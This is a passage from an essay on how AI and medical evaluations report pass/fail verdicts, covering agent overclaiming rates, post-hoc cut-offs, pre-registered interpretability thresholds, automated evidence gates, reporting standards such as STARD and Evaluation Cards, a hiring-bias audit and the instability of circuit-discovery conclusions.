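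Fixing the labelling rule also lets Stoffl and colleagues measure overclaiming. The agents give a verdict of yes, no or inconclusive without seeing the label. The overclaim rate is the share of yes verdicts whose label is not "supported". Over ten runs on each of 64 hypotheses, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an overclaim rate of 45 percent when it wrote a single analysis script. VERITAS had a rate of 20 percent with GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini, and 7 percent with small open-weight models.

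A low overclaim rate is easy to misread. In the small-model version of VERITAS, 24 percent of "refuted" labels also disagreed with the reference answer. Stoffl and colleagues attribute these false refutations to weak code that failed to find real effects. A single small model following the same steps had lower overclaim and false-refutation rates (4 and 9 percent), but it reached the right verdict on only 61 percent of hypotheses, compared with 71 percent for VERITAS. An overclaim can also be true. On the five hardest hypotheses, single models gave the right verdict up to 92 percent of the time but never produced statistics that justified the right label.

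A labelling rule cannot correct a bad analysis plan. One hypothesis in the benchmark was that brain tumours without a mutation in the IDH gene contain more tissue that lights up under contrast dye. The effect is among the largest in the benchmark. In four runs, the agents adjusted for tumour grade, which lies on the causal path between the mutation and the bright tissue, and so removed most of the effect. They got p = 0.593 and answered no to the hypothesis.

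### Choosing the cut-off afterwards

In diagnostic medicine, choosing a cut-off after seeing the data can badly distort a test's reported accuracy. Suppose a questionnaire screens for depression, with higher scores meaning more symptoms, and anyone who scores at or above a cut-off counts as positive. Its sensitivity is the share of depressed people who test positive. Two studies of equal size test the questionnaire on different groups of patients, and each reports results only for the cut-off that performs best overall in its own data.

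| Cut-off | Sensitivity, study 1 | Sensitivity, study 2 | Average of both | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% (published) | 95% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 10 | 65% | 90% | 77.5% | nothing |
| 12 | 50% | 85% (published) | 67.5% | 85% |

In study 1 the questionnaire misses many people, so the researchers favour a low cut-off. In study 2 it misses few, so the researchers can use a high cut-off, which produces fewer false alarms. A reviewer who combines the published figures finds that sensitivity rises from 80 to 85 percent as the cut-off rises. Sensitivity cannot rise this way within one group of patients, because everyone who scores at least 12 also scores at least 8. Although neither study reported a false number, the published figure is 7.5 points too low at a cut-off of 8 and 17.5 points too high at 12.

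If both teams had committed to a cut-off of 10, readers would have had figures of 65 and 90 percent, and a correct average. Publishing all three rows would have worked as well, so the example is evidence against choosing a cut-off after seeing the results, but not evidence that a fixed cut-off is better than a complete table. A chatbot's "misalignment rate" can be distorted in the same way if the researcher looks at the grades before choosing the one below which a reply counts as misaligned.

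### Four bars for one small model

McCann brought thresholds fixed in advance to interpretability, and was unusually frank about where they failed to help. McCann mainly studied a transformer with 104,448 parameters that reads sequences of three kinds of bracket. At each position, it outputs the type of bracket, the depth of nesting and whether the sequence is still valid. To set a standard for when such a network has been fully explained, McCann proposed comparing it with a reference version in which every part has a stated role. The comparison has to clear four "bars".

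| Bar | What it measures | Threshold | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Average KL divergence, a distance between two sets of output probabilities | below 0.0001 | An explanation that behaves differently from the network | 0.000174 |
| Parametric | Largest mean squared difference in weights, after undoing rearrangements that change nothing | below 0.001 | Different weights | 0 |
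| Causal | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching single components | above 0.99 | Right behaviour by the wrong internal route | 0.9996 |
| Predictive | Correlation between predicted and measured losses from ablating single components | above 0.99 | A wrong account of which components matter | 0.9997 |

McCann says that the three apparently clear passes are trivial and adds a column to the results to mark them. The remaining result looks like a near miss, by a factor of 1.74.

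The original plan was to write the reference version by hand as a small program and compile it into a transformer. But the compiler wasn't available, and McCann also came to think that a hand-written program would reflect only its author's beliefs. So the reference became the trained network itself, slightly simplified, with its original weights and a label on each part.

The causal and predictive bars became trivial in a less obvious way. The plan called for predicting each component's effect by attribution patching, which takes the gradient (the slope of the loss) at one point and extrapolates. In five trained copies of the network, these predictions had correlations of −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59 with the measured effects. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which adds up the slope along the whole path from the component's average activation a to its actual activation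 b:

L(b) − L(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇L(a + t(b − a)) · (b − a) dt

The left side is the change in loss L between the two activations, which the ablation also measures, and the right side is the prediction. Calculus guarantees that the two are equal, so a correlation of 0.9996 shows only that the computer approximated the integral well. The threshold stayed at 0.99, but a measure that could have missed it was replaced with one that was guaranteed to meet it.

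According to McCann, the remaining threshold, the behavioural one, is based on comparing the network with the exactly correct answers to the bracket task. It therefore mainly measures how well the network performs the task, and a network with a quite different mechanism could come just as close. The result of 0.000174 is an average over three outputs: 0.000363 for depth, 0.000122 for validity and 0.0000375 for bracket type. Only the bracket-type figure is below the threshold. McCann traced most of the miss to positions where the network divides its probability between two neighbouring depths.

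To meet this threshold, McCann also replaced the planned training penalty on large weights with a different penalty. The planned one would have kept the error per token near 0.001, roughly ten times too high. The paper calls this change the project's one deviation from the plan, but it also reports the new reference, the new prediction method and a test on 10 million samples instead of 100 million.

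Because the thresholds were fixed in advance, McCann reported the near miss as a miss. The commitment also made a later, harder test informative. McCann trained four more networks from different starting points, sharing only the input and output weights, and checked whether the explanation of the first network applied to them. Three of the four passed the behavioural threshold. In all four, the largest weight difference was more than 260 times the threshold, and the correlations lay between 0.52 and 0.69, against a threshold of 0.99. The causal and predictive thresholds applied to the same measurement here, so there were effectively three tests. Without the 0.99 threshold, McCann could easily have described 0.69 as moderate agreement and stopped. Instead, McCann looked for the cause and found that the networks' internal coordinates are rotated relative to one another.

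On this evidence, fixing a threshold in advance is of little use unless the researcher also fixes the measure, the comparison and the data, and checks that a wrong explanation could fail. McCann ran one check of this last kind, using a copy of the network with a deliberately blurred depth output. The copy scored 977 times worse on the behavioural test and also failed the parametric one.

### Eleven thresholds in a file

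Rabby and Auer (2026), in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, went further. They published every threshold they used to judge their measurements, and they wrote the thresholds to a configuration file before computing any result. They studied a network that learns to predict a representation of one missing part of a scientific paper, such as its method, from the other parts. To test the network, they had it pick out the right missing part from 57,903 candidates. They measured its performance in bits, where zero is chance, each halving of the right answer's typical rank adds one bit, and the maximum is 14.379.

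| Measurement | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bits recovered by a system | below 1.0 | The system has "collapsed" |
| Bits recovered by a simple probe | above 4.0 | The visible parts encode which paper this is |
| Bits recovered by a control | above 1.0 | The control is capable of the task |
| Gap between a control and the model under test | below 0.001 bits | The control is not a separate system |
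| Error level for comparing two systems on the same queries | 0.05 | The difference counts |
| Gap between simulation and observation | up to 1.0 bit | The simulation reproduces the result |
| Effect of unevenly spread representations | above 0.5 bits | They are a material cause |
| Accuracy on a reasoning test | below 0.70 | The test carries no signal |
| Exact duplicates in a proposed training target | above 20% | The target is unusable |
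| Difference in how generic two classes of text are | above 0.15 | The target is unusable |
| Number of links in the target | below 2,000 | The target is unusable |

The first model recovered 0.00 bits, so it had collapsed, although the two health checks researchers normally use both looked fine. A positive control run through the same code recovered 14.22 bits, which rules out a broken test.

The fourth row exists because an earlier version of the software compared the model with itself and reported the result as a positive control that agreed to four decimal places. The software now discards such controls and returns "vacuous" if no eligible control remains. In a related experiment with four conditions, a condition likewise gets no verdict if its specified training method or data is unavailable. A tool limited to "pass" and "fail" would have to give a verdict in both cases. Two of the four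 conditions had no result when the paper came out, so Rabby and Auer say they can't yet tell which of two differences explains the gap between their model and the control.

Rabby and Auer had planned to train on links between claims and the evidence against them, but they stopped the project because the data failed two thresholds fixed in advance. As the last rows of the table show, 25.96 percent of the evidence consisted of exact duplicates, mostly placeholder text, and the genericness gap was 0.238. They point out that without the earlier thresholds, the poor data would have looked like an excuse for a null result.

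The table gives the meaning of each threshold but not the reason for its value, and some of the values matter. One model scored 0.711 on the reasoning test, just above the threshold of 0.70. The paper also states that no model in its main comparison fell below that threshold, but the comparison includes the collapsed model, which scored 0.567. A check can also hide an error. The software runs 20 self-tests before it measures anything, and an early version of one compared a count with an incorrect number that someone had entered by hand. The test passed, which hid the failure of one of the researchers' predictions.

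### Automatic gates and what they cost

McCann's bars and Rabby and Auer's file each served a single project. In *CONFIRM*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a set of gates for findings in general and measured the gates' errors using brain-imaging studies run by AI agents. A language model turns a question into an analysis plan. The software then locks the plan and computes an identifier from its contents, so that any later change would show. It reads the outcome data only after the plan is locked.

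A finding must meet five criteria. It must remain significant after correction for the number of tests. The analysis must include every measured difference in scan site, scanner or software that is related to the comparison. The design must have 80 percent power to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. At least 60 percent of a fixed set of alternative analyses must agree. Finally, the effect must appear in the same direction with p < 0.05 in every replication dataset.

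The first gate corrects for repeated attempts. It counts the tests the agent declared, the tests in its log and the tests the code fitted, and takes the largest count. For a claim about a single brain measure, it then divides 0.05 by that count to set the p-value threshold. An agent that tried 20 comparisons therefore needs p ≤ 0.0025, which cuts the chance of at least one false alarm from 64 percent to about 5 percent.

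Wei and colleagues tried the gates on 70 claims that they could check against published research.

| | Literature supports the claim | Literature does not |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIRM accepted | 21 | 2 |
| CONFIRM withheld | 30 | 17 |

CONFIRM withheld 59 percent of the 51 claims that have support in the literature and 89 percent of the 19 that don't. An acceptance is informative, since 91 percent of the accepted claims have support, compared with 73 percent of all 70. A refusal is much less informative, because 30 of the 47 withheld claims also have support. If the literature is right, a reader who takes "withheld" to mean "false" will be wrong more often than right.

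About 87 percent of the supported claims that CONFIRM withheld failed to replicate in the second dataset, and Wei and colleagues conclude that those effects don't hold in these data. But Amrhein et al. calculated that real effects often fail to replicate too, and the experiment can't show whether the withheld claims were false or were real effects that failed to replicate. The experiment also included only 19 unsupported claims, and the 2 acceptances among them are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 33 percent.

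A much simpler rule did about as well as CONFIRM on published claims. Wei and colleagues compared the two on 46 claims about single brain measures. The simpler rule, which only requires p < 0.05 in the right direction in every dataset, accepted 16 of the 31 supported claims and 2 of the 15 unsupported ones. CONFIRM accepted 15 and 2, respectively.

Wei and colleagues tested the gates on 150 claims that they had deliberately spoiled. The simple filter accepted 28 percent of these, and CONFIRM accepted none. Most of the difference came from 42 claims in which the groups being compared came largely from different scan sites, so that a difference between scanners could be mistaken for a difference between brains. The filter accepted nearly all of them. So did a language model acting as judge, even though it had all the evidence, including how strongly site was related to the comparison. This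 is evidence against leaving the verdict to whoever reads the complete results, at least when the reader is a language model. But a fixed rule catches only what its author thought of. Without its gate for scan sites, CONFIRM would have accepted 24 percent of the spoiled claims. The spoiled claims were also designed to break the requirements that the gates check, so this result is little evidence that CONFIRM would catch other flaws.

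They also let the system write and test 289 plans of its own. It confirmed 74 and withheld 215, and they later re-ran most of these on data not used for the first verdict.

| Result on new data | 65 confirmed claims | 144 withheld claims |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all five gates again | 16 (25%) | 5 (3%) |
| Passed the replication gate | 41 (63%) | 22 (15%) |

The first verdict was a good guide to which claims would hold up better, but three-quarters of the confirmed claims didn't earn the label a second time. Much of this was due to sample size, since 22 of the 65 failed only the power gate, which depends on the size of the study and not on the effect. Of the 63 claims that replicated in the new data, 22 were ones that CONFIRM had withheld.

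The system can also revise a withheld claim and try again, which roughly tests whether a definite failure is useful. CONFIRM withheld one claim, that older people have larger ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), because the plan had left out the version of the image-processing software, which was related to age. The language model added the version to the analysis, and the revised claim passed, including on new data. Over 215 withheld claims, naming the failed gate led to 70 revisions that passed every gate, against 49 when the model was told only that the claim had failed. Of the revisions tested on new data, 17 percent held up when the gate had been named and 7 percent when it had not. Both figures are below the 25 percent for claims that passed on their first, locked plan. The revised claims were probably weaker to begin with, but a gap is also expected when an analyst keeps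 adjusting a plan until something passes, even with a correction for every attempt.

Researchers using CONFIRM choose how strict to be before they see the results. The loosest setting uses only the gates for repeated testing and for site and scanner differences. Of the 46 claims about single measures, this setting accepted 19 that the literature supports and 6 that it doesn't, while the full set of gates accepted 15 and 2. A researcher looking for ideas to follow up might accept four more unsupported claims to gain four more supported ones, but one about to publish a clinical finding probably wouldn't.

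## The case for publishing the verdict with everything behind it

A researcher who uses CONFIRM chooses one level of strictness, but readers may need another. Supporters of a third position would let the researcher state a verdict as long as readers can recompute it, see how close the result came to the threshold, and apply their own threshold. They agree that a bare verdict discards evidence and that authors should commit to a threshold before seeing the result, and they think a single report can address both concerns.

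The margin has to appear next to the verdict, and the published data have to be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the calculation. Without the margin, people who read only the summary can't tell a near miss from a disaster, because both are reported as a "fail". Even a complete table in an appendix doesn't help those readers. If the table contains only averages or omits runs that the author dropped, nobody can derive the verdict from it.

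### One exam, reported three ways

Model A answered 79 of 100 questions correctly on an exam with a pass mark of 80, and Model B answered 81. The shortest report is "A failed and B passed." A report without a verdict would give the scores instead.

| Model | Correct answers | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 79 of 100 | 71 to 87 |
| B | 81 of 100 | 73 to 89 |

Readers of this table can see that the exam barely distinguishes the two models, but not whether anyone had promised to require a score of 80.

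A full entry for model A might look like this (the details are invented).

| Field | Entry for model A |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail, by one question |
| Estimate and interval | 79 of 100 correct, 71 to 87 percent |
| Baseline | 25 percent, from guessing among four options |
| Threshold | At least 80 correct |
| Reason for the threshold | It passes 15 percent of models with a true accuracy of 75 percent, which are unfit for the job, and fails 7 percent of models with 85 percent, which are fit |
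| Date fixed | 2 March, eight days before the first run |
| Settings tried | Two prompts. The plan named the first as the official one. With the second, A scored 82 |
| Exclusions | Two of the original 102 questions had faulty answer keys, and the developer removed them before the first run |
| Permitted conclusion | A did not reach the mark. The result does not show that A's true accuracy is below 80 percent, or that A is worse than B |
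| Data | One row for each question, prompt and model |

The line on settings matters most here, because A would have passed with the other prompt. A developer who published only a verdict could have used the 82 and left out the 79. The full entry prevents this only if the date and the plan are genuine, so somebody outside the company must be able to check them.

Readers can also do their own calculations. Someone who needs a score of at least 85 can see that both models fall short. A reader who checks the rows and finds that two of the answers marked wrong for A are correct can raise its score to 81, which is a pass.

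Software can fill in most of this entry, but a person has to write the reason for the threshold and the permitted conclusion. Those two lines probably do the most to prevent an overclaim.

### Twenty years of a similar rule in medicine

Medical researchers have had a standard of this kind since 2003. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report. Under one item, authors should define each cut-off, give the reason for it, and say whether it was pre-specified or exploratory. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* contain a similar item and explain that a pre-specified cut-off may come from earlier studies, clinical practice or the manufacturer, while an exploratory one comes from the study's own data. An exploratory cut-off therefore carries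 the risk of distortion that the depression questionnaire illustrated.

STARD allows exploratory cut-offs as long as authors label them as such. An interpretability researcher could follow the same rule by reporting that a circuit passed at the planned faithfulness threshold of 0.9 and would also have passed at an exploratory threshold of 0.95.

How researchers handle indeterminate results can decide the verdict. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and a test gives 80 positive results, 10 negative ones and 10 that nobody can read. The test's sensitivity is 89 percent if researchers drop the unreadable results and 80 percent if they count them as negative. With a pass mark of 85 percent, the test passes only if they drop them. Refusals and garbled answers create the same problem in AI evaluations.

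Under STARD, studies should also report either a cross-tabulation of the test results against the patients' true condition or the distribution of the test results. A cross-tabulation counts the right and wrong results at the chosen cut-off, so readers can recompute the sensitivity. Readers need the full distribution to try a different cut-off, but a study can comply with STARD without reporting it. Bossuyt and colleagues add that dividing continuous test results into positives and negatives may not always be appropriate.

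Authors have been slow to comply. After the 2003 version, the average study reported only 1.4 more items than before, according to Bossuyt and colleagues. In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, 74 studies of bedside ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. The omissions include items that readers need in order to check a verdict. Fewer than a fifth of the 114 studies in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* gave a cross-tabulation, and fewer than a fifth explained how they handled indeterminate results.

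Making the standard compulsory may help. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compares 39 articles that the journal *Radiology* published in 2015 with 27 from 2019, when authors had to use STARD. The share that stated objectives and hypotheses rose from 31 to 59 percent, and the share that explained whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience sample rose from 56 to 93 percent. A comparison of two years, with so few articles, can't show that the rule caused the improvement.

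### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list of this kind for AI evaluations, based on 730 recommendations in 52 papers. Several of the list's items cover what a reader would need to dispute a verdict.

| Topic | What evaluators should report |
|---|---|
| Baselines | How people, earlier models or random guessing score, and what score the evaluators expected before the run |
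| Sensitivity | How much the results change with the prompt, chance and the software, and why they differ from earlier reports |
| Decision criteria | The thresholds and decision rules they registered before the run, any departures from them, and how the conclusions relate to them |
| Uncertainty | Which sources of variation the estimate covers, which it leaves out, and the smallest effect the study could detect |
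| Disputed interpretations | Notable disagreements, including unresolved ones, and the evidence for each side |
| Data | Result files, or some other form of access |

STARD has no item on disputed interpretations. Such an item for METR's time horizons could note that Nguyen and Fithian consider a plot of success against task length more complete than the 50 percent horizon.

Reuel and colleagues also built a website that gathers published results and shows what is missing from them. It gives no grades and has no pass marks. They argue that whether a score is good enough depends on the use and the jurisdiction. In June 2026 the site held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests). The software grouped these into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure. Of these combinations, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The settings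 usually missing were the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its answers.

Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2 percent had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their results differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of 181 cases. GPT-5's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent across three organisations, so a threshold of 90 percent would give opposite verdicts depending on the source.

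Another of their findings, that the median benchmark has only 10.7 percent of its documentation (3 of 28 fields), is weaker than it looks. The site takes most of this information from automatically generated descriptions, and it had one for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description were 93 percent complete and the rest 11 percent. So the median mostly shows that the typical benchmark did not yet have a generated description, though it may be well documented elsewhere. The same caution applies to the field for a preregistration link, which was empty for every benchmark.

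The site has no pass marks, but it does apply a threshold by flagging any two scores that differ by more than 5 percent. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold does not account for sampling error. If a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent takes two separate sets of 100 questions, its scores will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time, and the site will flag a difference due only to chance. With 10,000 questions in each set, a gap of 3 points would be more than five standard errors, but the site would not flag it. The research view shows the size of the gap and the settings that differ, so a reader can overrule the flag. In practice, the site is an example of the third position, which is to publish a verdict together with its evidence.

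### An "investigate" band

A tool can also give more than two verdicts. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that ranks job applicants. The researchers used language models to write CVs for 100 fictional candidates, plus nine versions of each CV that kept the qualifications but changed personal details such as sex, age or disability. Their software compared the rankings on nine measures and labelled each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail". Unlike Rabby and Auer, they give the basis for every threshold. Four of the nine measures are below.

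| Measure | Pass | Investigate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top ten who stay there, relative to the neutral CVs | at least 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.80 | The "four-fifths" rule on selection rates in US employment law |
| Ranking quality (how near the top suitable candidates appear) | at least 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.80 | Analogy with the four-fifths rule |
| Average change in rank, divided by 10 | up to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.70 | The authors' own policy |
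| Average change in score | up to 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.05 | The authors' own policy |

Suppose the exam has a middle band, so that 85 or more is a pass, 75 or less is a fail, and anything between is "investigate". A model with a true accuracy of 80 percent now gets "investigate" 74 percent of the time. Two copies of it receive opposite verdicts in about 3 percent of cases, compared with half under the single mark of 80. Borderline scores are still a problem, since a model with a true accuracy of 85 percent passes only slightly more than half the time. But when it doesn't pass, it almost always gets "investigate", which is a less serious error than "fail".

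A fixed-width band also doesn't account for sample size. On a 10,000-question exam, a score of 82 percent would be precise to within a point but would still be labeled "investigate". The "underpowered" label in VERITAS and Williams's "inconclusive" depend on how much the data can show, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

The hiring audit produced 90 results, of which 86 were "pass", 4 "investigate" and none "fail". One of the four concerned the CVs of older women with a disability, which moved an average of 5.3 places, giving 0.533 against a limit of 0.50. A reader who saw only the label might suspect that the system had marked these women down, but their average score had risen slightly. Another of the four concerned the ranking quality of the neutral CVs, at 0.786, which has nothing to do with bias. Yashwant and colleagues therefore want every label to appear with its value,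 interval and p-value. (They also advise rounding values before comparing them with a threshold. A computer that subtracts 0.95 from 1 gets 0.050000000000000044, which would fail a limit of 0.05.)

The software then combined everything into one number. With F fails and I "investigate" results out of N, the risk score is

(3F + I) / 3N

which is 4/270, or 1.5 percent. Anything below 15 percent is "LOW RISK". Under this formula, 13 of the 90 results could fail outright and the label would still be "LOW RISK" if the rest passed. Seven of the 86 passes also come from comparing the neutral CVs with themselves, which Rabby and Auer's software would have called "vacuous".

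A more serious weakness is that the software ranks each version of the CVs only against other CVs of the same version, so older women with a disability compete only with one another. If the system lowered all their scores by the same amount, their order would not change, and eight of the nine measures would be exactly the same as for the neutral CVs. Only the average change in score could reveal the penalty. A reader can work this out from the published method but not from the label "LOW RISK", which is a good argument for publishing the method alongside it.

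The audit still falls short of the third position's standard. Readers can see the margins and try other thresholds on the published figures, but they can't recompute those figures, because the company that ran the audit has not released the CVs, the code or the full report. It will consider individual requests for them. The results also come from a single run, and the authors say trials must be repeated before anyone relies on such results, including for legal purposes.

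### Do two thresholds make it easier to shop for one?

Yashwant and colleagues propose reporting each result under a strict threshold and a relaxed one. For the average change in score, the strict limit is 0.02 and the relaxed one 0.04. The relaxed tier is for executives and lawyers who look only at the colour of the label and might take a trivial deviation for an alarm. (Their example is a deviation of 1.2 percent, which would pass the strict tier anyway.)

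They also warn of "threshold-shopping", which means adjusting thresholds after the fact until the desired colours appear. They would prevent it by declaring both tiers before computing any result and running the experiment once with a locked configuration.

Two fixed marks limit how much a developer can gain by choosing which result to quote. Suppose the exam has a strict mark of 84 and a relaxed mark of 80. An unfit model with a true accuracy of 75 percent reaches the strict mark about 2 percent of the time and the relaxed mark 15 percent of the time. Every score that passes the strict mark also passes the relaxed one, so a developer who may quote either gets the unfit model through only 15 percent of the time. A developer who may quote the best of three separate exams gets it past the relaxed mark 39 percent of the time.

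Readers who see both tiers side by side learn whether a score passes both thresholds, only the relaxed one, or neither, which is more than a single threshold would tell them. But if they see only one "pass" and assume it refers to the strict threshold, an unfit model is about seven times as likely to pass as they think.

Two tiers therefore reduce the risk if authors publish both limits beforehand and always show them together, but increase it if each tier goes to a different audience. Yashwant and colleagues insist on showing both, but they designed the relaxed tier for the people least likely to notice which tier they are looking at, and they did not test the display on any readers. They also give a relaxed limit for only one of the nine measures, so someone could still choose relaxed limits for the other eight after seeing the results.

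### Tracing a claim to its evidence

Interpretability claims are harder to check than scores because they depend on long chains of choices. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both explanations were partly right and that the studies' methods made them impossible to compare.

The proposed remedy is to link each claim to the experiments, plots and assumptions it depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, software would alert everyone who follows the claim. Researchers would also report their interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in a standard format, so that an auditor could recompute the statistics.

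Lan and colleagues want the guidelines for such audits to require only what a sound experiment needs, with a reason for each requirement. They would leave out exact thresholds where the right value varies from case to case. For example, they would ask that tests of steering (changing a model's activations to influence its output) represent the real task, but would not set a number for steering "well". However, they also sketch letter grades for circuits, with cut-offs such as 0.95 and 0.90, and give no reasons for those values.

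One example of an audit uses an invented study of a model that reads descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The researchers patch individual components and claim to have found the ones that recognise urgent cases. The auditors inspect the prompts, repeat the experiment with new random seeds and get similar effects. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the components have no effect or a negative one, and the central claim fails.

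Patching a component can make an answer more probable without changing the logit difference between that answer and its alternative. A model turns raw scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the scores are 1 for "urgent", 2 for "non-urgent" and 3 for some irrelevant word. The probability of "urgent" is then 9 percent. If patching lowers the irrelevant word's score to 0 and changes nothing else, the probability of "urgent" rises to 24 percent. The logit difference, which is the score for "urgent" minus the score for "non-urgent", is −1 both before and after, so the model still prefers "non-urgent" to "urgent".

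Lan and colleagues also built a simple checker for claims about minimal circuits. A language model reads a written explanation and decides whether it contains evidence for each of ten guidelines, such as whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, whether its parts are necessary and whether the authors compared it with null baselines. On a toy explanation of the indirect object identification circuit, the checker gave eight ticks and two crosses. The crosses were for not repeating the analysis with other random seeds and not checking whether ties during pruning could have led to a different circuit.

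The two crosses are useful because they show a researcher what to do next. The eight ticks are less informative, because the checker doesn't rerun anything and a tick means only that the text appears to offer evidence. None of the ten guidelines covers whether the metric suits the claim, so the heart-attack study could have received all ten ticks. Lan and colleagues tried the checker on a single example and give no error rate. The scorecard they print lists the verdicts without the passages they are based on.

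They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Reuel and colleagues have the same worry about their completeness scores, which measure how well someone documented an evaluation, not how good it was. They concede that they can't fully prevent developers from advertising a high score as proof of quality.

### What it costs, and who can release the data

Full entries take time to write, and researchers have often ignored requests for them. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists are laborious and duplicate work that teams have already done for other documents, which is why they collect information automatically where they can. A measuring tool already has the settings, exclusions and number of runs, so it can print them without extra work from the researcher.

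Storing a right-or-wrong result for every question takes little space. The ranking that Chandrahas re-analysed had nine models and 14,042 questions, which comes to 126,378 rows and fits in an ordinary spreadsheet. Full transcripts take far more space, especially when an agent works on one task for hours, and they may contain private or dangerous material.

Publishing the questions is a bigger problem, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. METR avoids this by keeping most tasks private but publishing the outcomes. Outsiders have used those outcomes to re-analyse the time horizons, but they can't tell from outcomes alone whether a task was broken or the scoring was unfair.

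When evaluators can't release their data, the *Evaluation Cards* framework suggests providing representative samples, giving controlled access or letting others run the test offline. Evaluators can also publish a cryptographic hash of a private plan, a short code that anyone with the file can compute and that in practice changes if the file changes. When the evaluators later release the plan, readers can recompute the hash to confirm that the plan is the original. Evaluations of dangerous abilities raise further difficulties, and those for chemical and biological risks have their own reporting standard, STREAM.

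For most tests made up of separate questions, evaluators could release the outcome of each question now, with a code number in place of its text. Readers could then recompute the verdict, compare models question by question, and apply a different threshold. They would still need to see the questions to check whether they were any good.

### Where the three positions disagree

The three positions disagree partly about facts. One is how often a verdict survives a reasonable change of prompt, metric or random seed. If it usually does, publishing it does little harm, and if it often flips, the case for a complete table is stronger. Another is how often a pass supports the claim that people make from it, since even a stable verdict can be about the wrong thing. The positions also make different assumptions about readers. Supporters of full entries expect people to look past the first line, and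 supporters of complete tables expect them to interpret the numbers sensibly without a verdict. Finally, someone deciding whether to release a model may need a threshold that everyone agreed on beforehand, or may do better by weighing all the results.

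## Whether verdicts survive reasonable changes in the analysis

Researchers can check whether two competent analysts would reach the same verdict by repeating a study with different but equally defensible choices and counting how often the conclusion changes. When Mahale did this for circuit discovery, the conclusion changed in most cases.

### One task, 15,840 analyses

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documents that explain the general logic of those systems. Mahale asked whether two analysts using circuit discovery for this purpose, on the same model and with the same software, would file compatible statements. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. The analysts' choices came from published implementations.

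| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score connections | 7 |
| What replaces the activations outside the circuit | 7 |
| Altered prompts that supply the replacement | 4, for five of the seven replacement methods |
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed that selects the prompts | 5 |

The replacement methods and altered prompts combine in 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways, so the full grid has 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. One objective crashed every time on the software library's own standard task, leaving 15,840 specifications.

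A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale wrote the rule as ordinary code because a language model would have added its own variation to the statements.

Two numbers summarise how well the statements agree. The flip rate is the share of pairs of specifications that give different statements, and the modal share is the share of specifications that give the most common one. Suppose ten analyses place a circuit in the early layers five times, the late layers three times and the middle layers twice. They form 45 pairs, of which 10 agree on early, 3 on late and 1 on middle. The other 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 69 percent, and the modal share is 50 percent. If n_c of N analyses give statement c, then

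flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

An even split between early and late would also have a modal share of 50 percent, but its flip rate would be only 56 percent.

In Mahale's grid, 7,561 specifications produced a circuit, and 73.2 percent of pairs of these specifications gave different statements. With nine statements in use, this flip rate could not have gone much above 89 percent. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 percent of the specifications. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", contradicts it and came from 28.5 percent. Even the simplest version of the statement, with only two possible values, differed in 39.5 percent of pairs.

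The study itself uses thresholds, which Mahale set in advance. A flip rate above 20 percent would count as unstable, and a statement would be fit to file only if its modal share reached 95, 90 or 80 percent, depending on how much disagreement the regulator tolerates. Mahale also drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each outcome.

### Fixing one choice, and the analyses that found nothing

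If a regulator required everyone to use the same metric, the flip rate would fall to 59.4 percent. Standardising any other single choice would leave it above 70 percent (73.1 percent for the seed). The metric therefore affects the statement more than any other single choice does, but it accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale). The replacement method and altered prompts together account for 79 percent of that variance.

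The 59.4 percent figure needs careful interpretation because Mahale's rule discarded analyses without a large enough effect. The rule removed 52.3 percent of the specifications, and it did so very unevenly.

| Metric | Specifications discarded |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (how much is lost without the circuit) | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency (how much the circuit achieves alone) | 77.9% |

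Each metric was used in a quarter of the planned specifications, but comprehensiveness accounted for 52 percent of the specifications that survived and about 77 percent of the pairs that share a metric. The 59.4 percent agreement rate therefore mostly reflects analysts who all use comprehensiveness. Analysts who all used the logit difference might agree more or less often.

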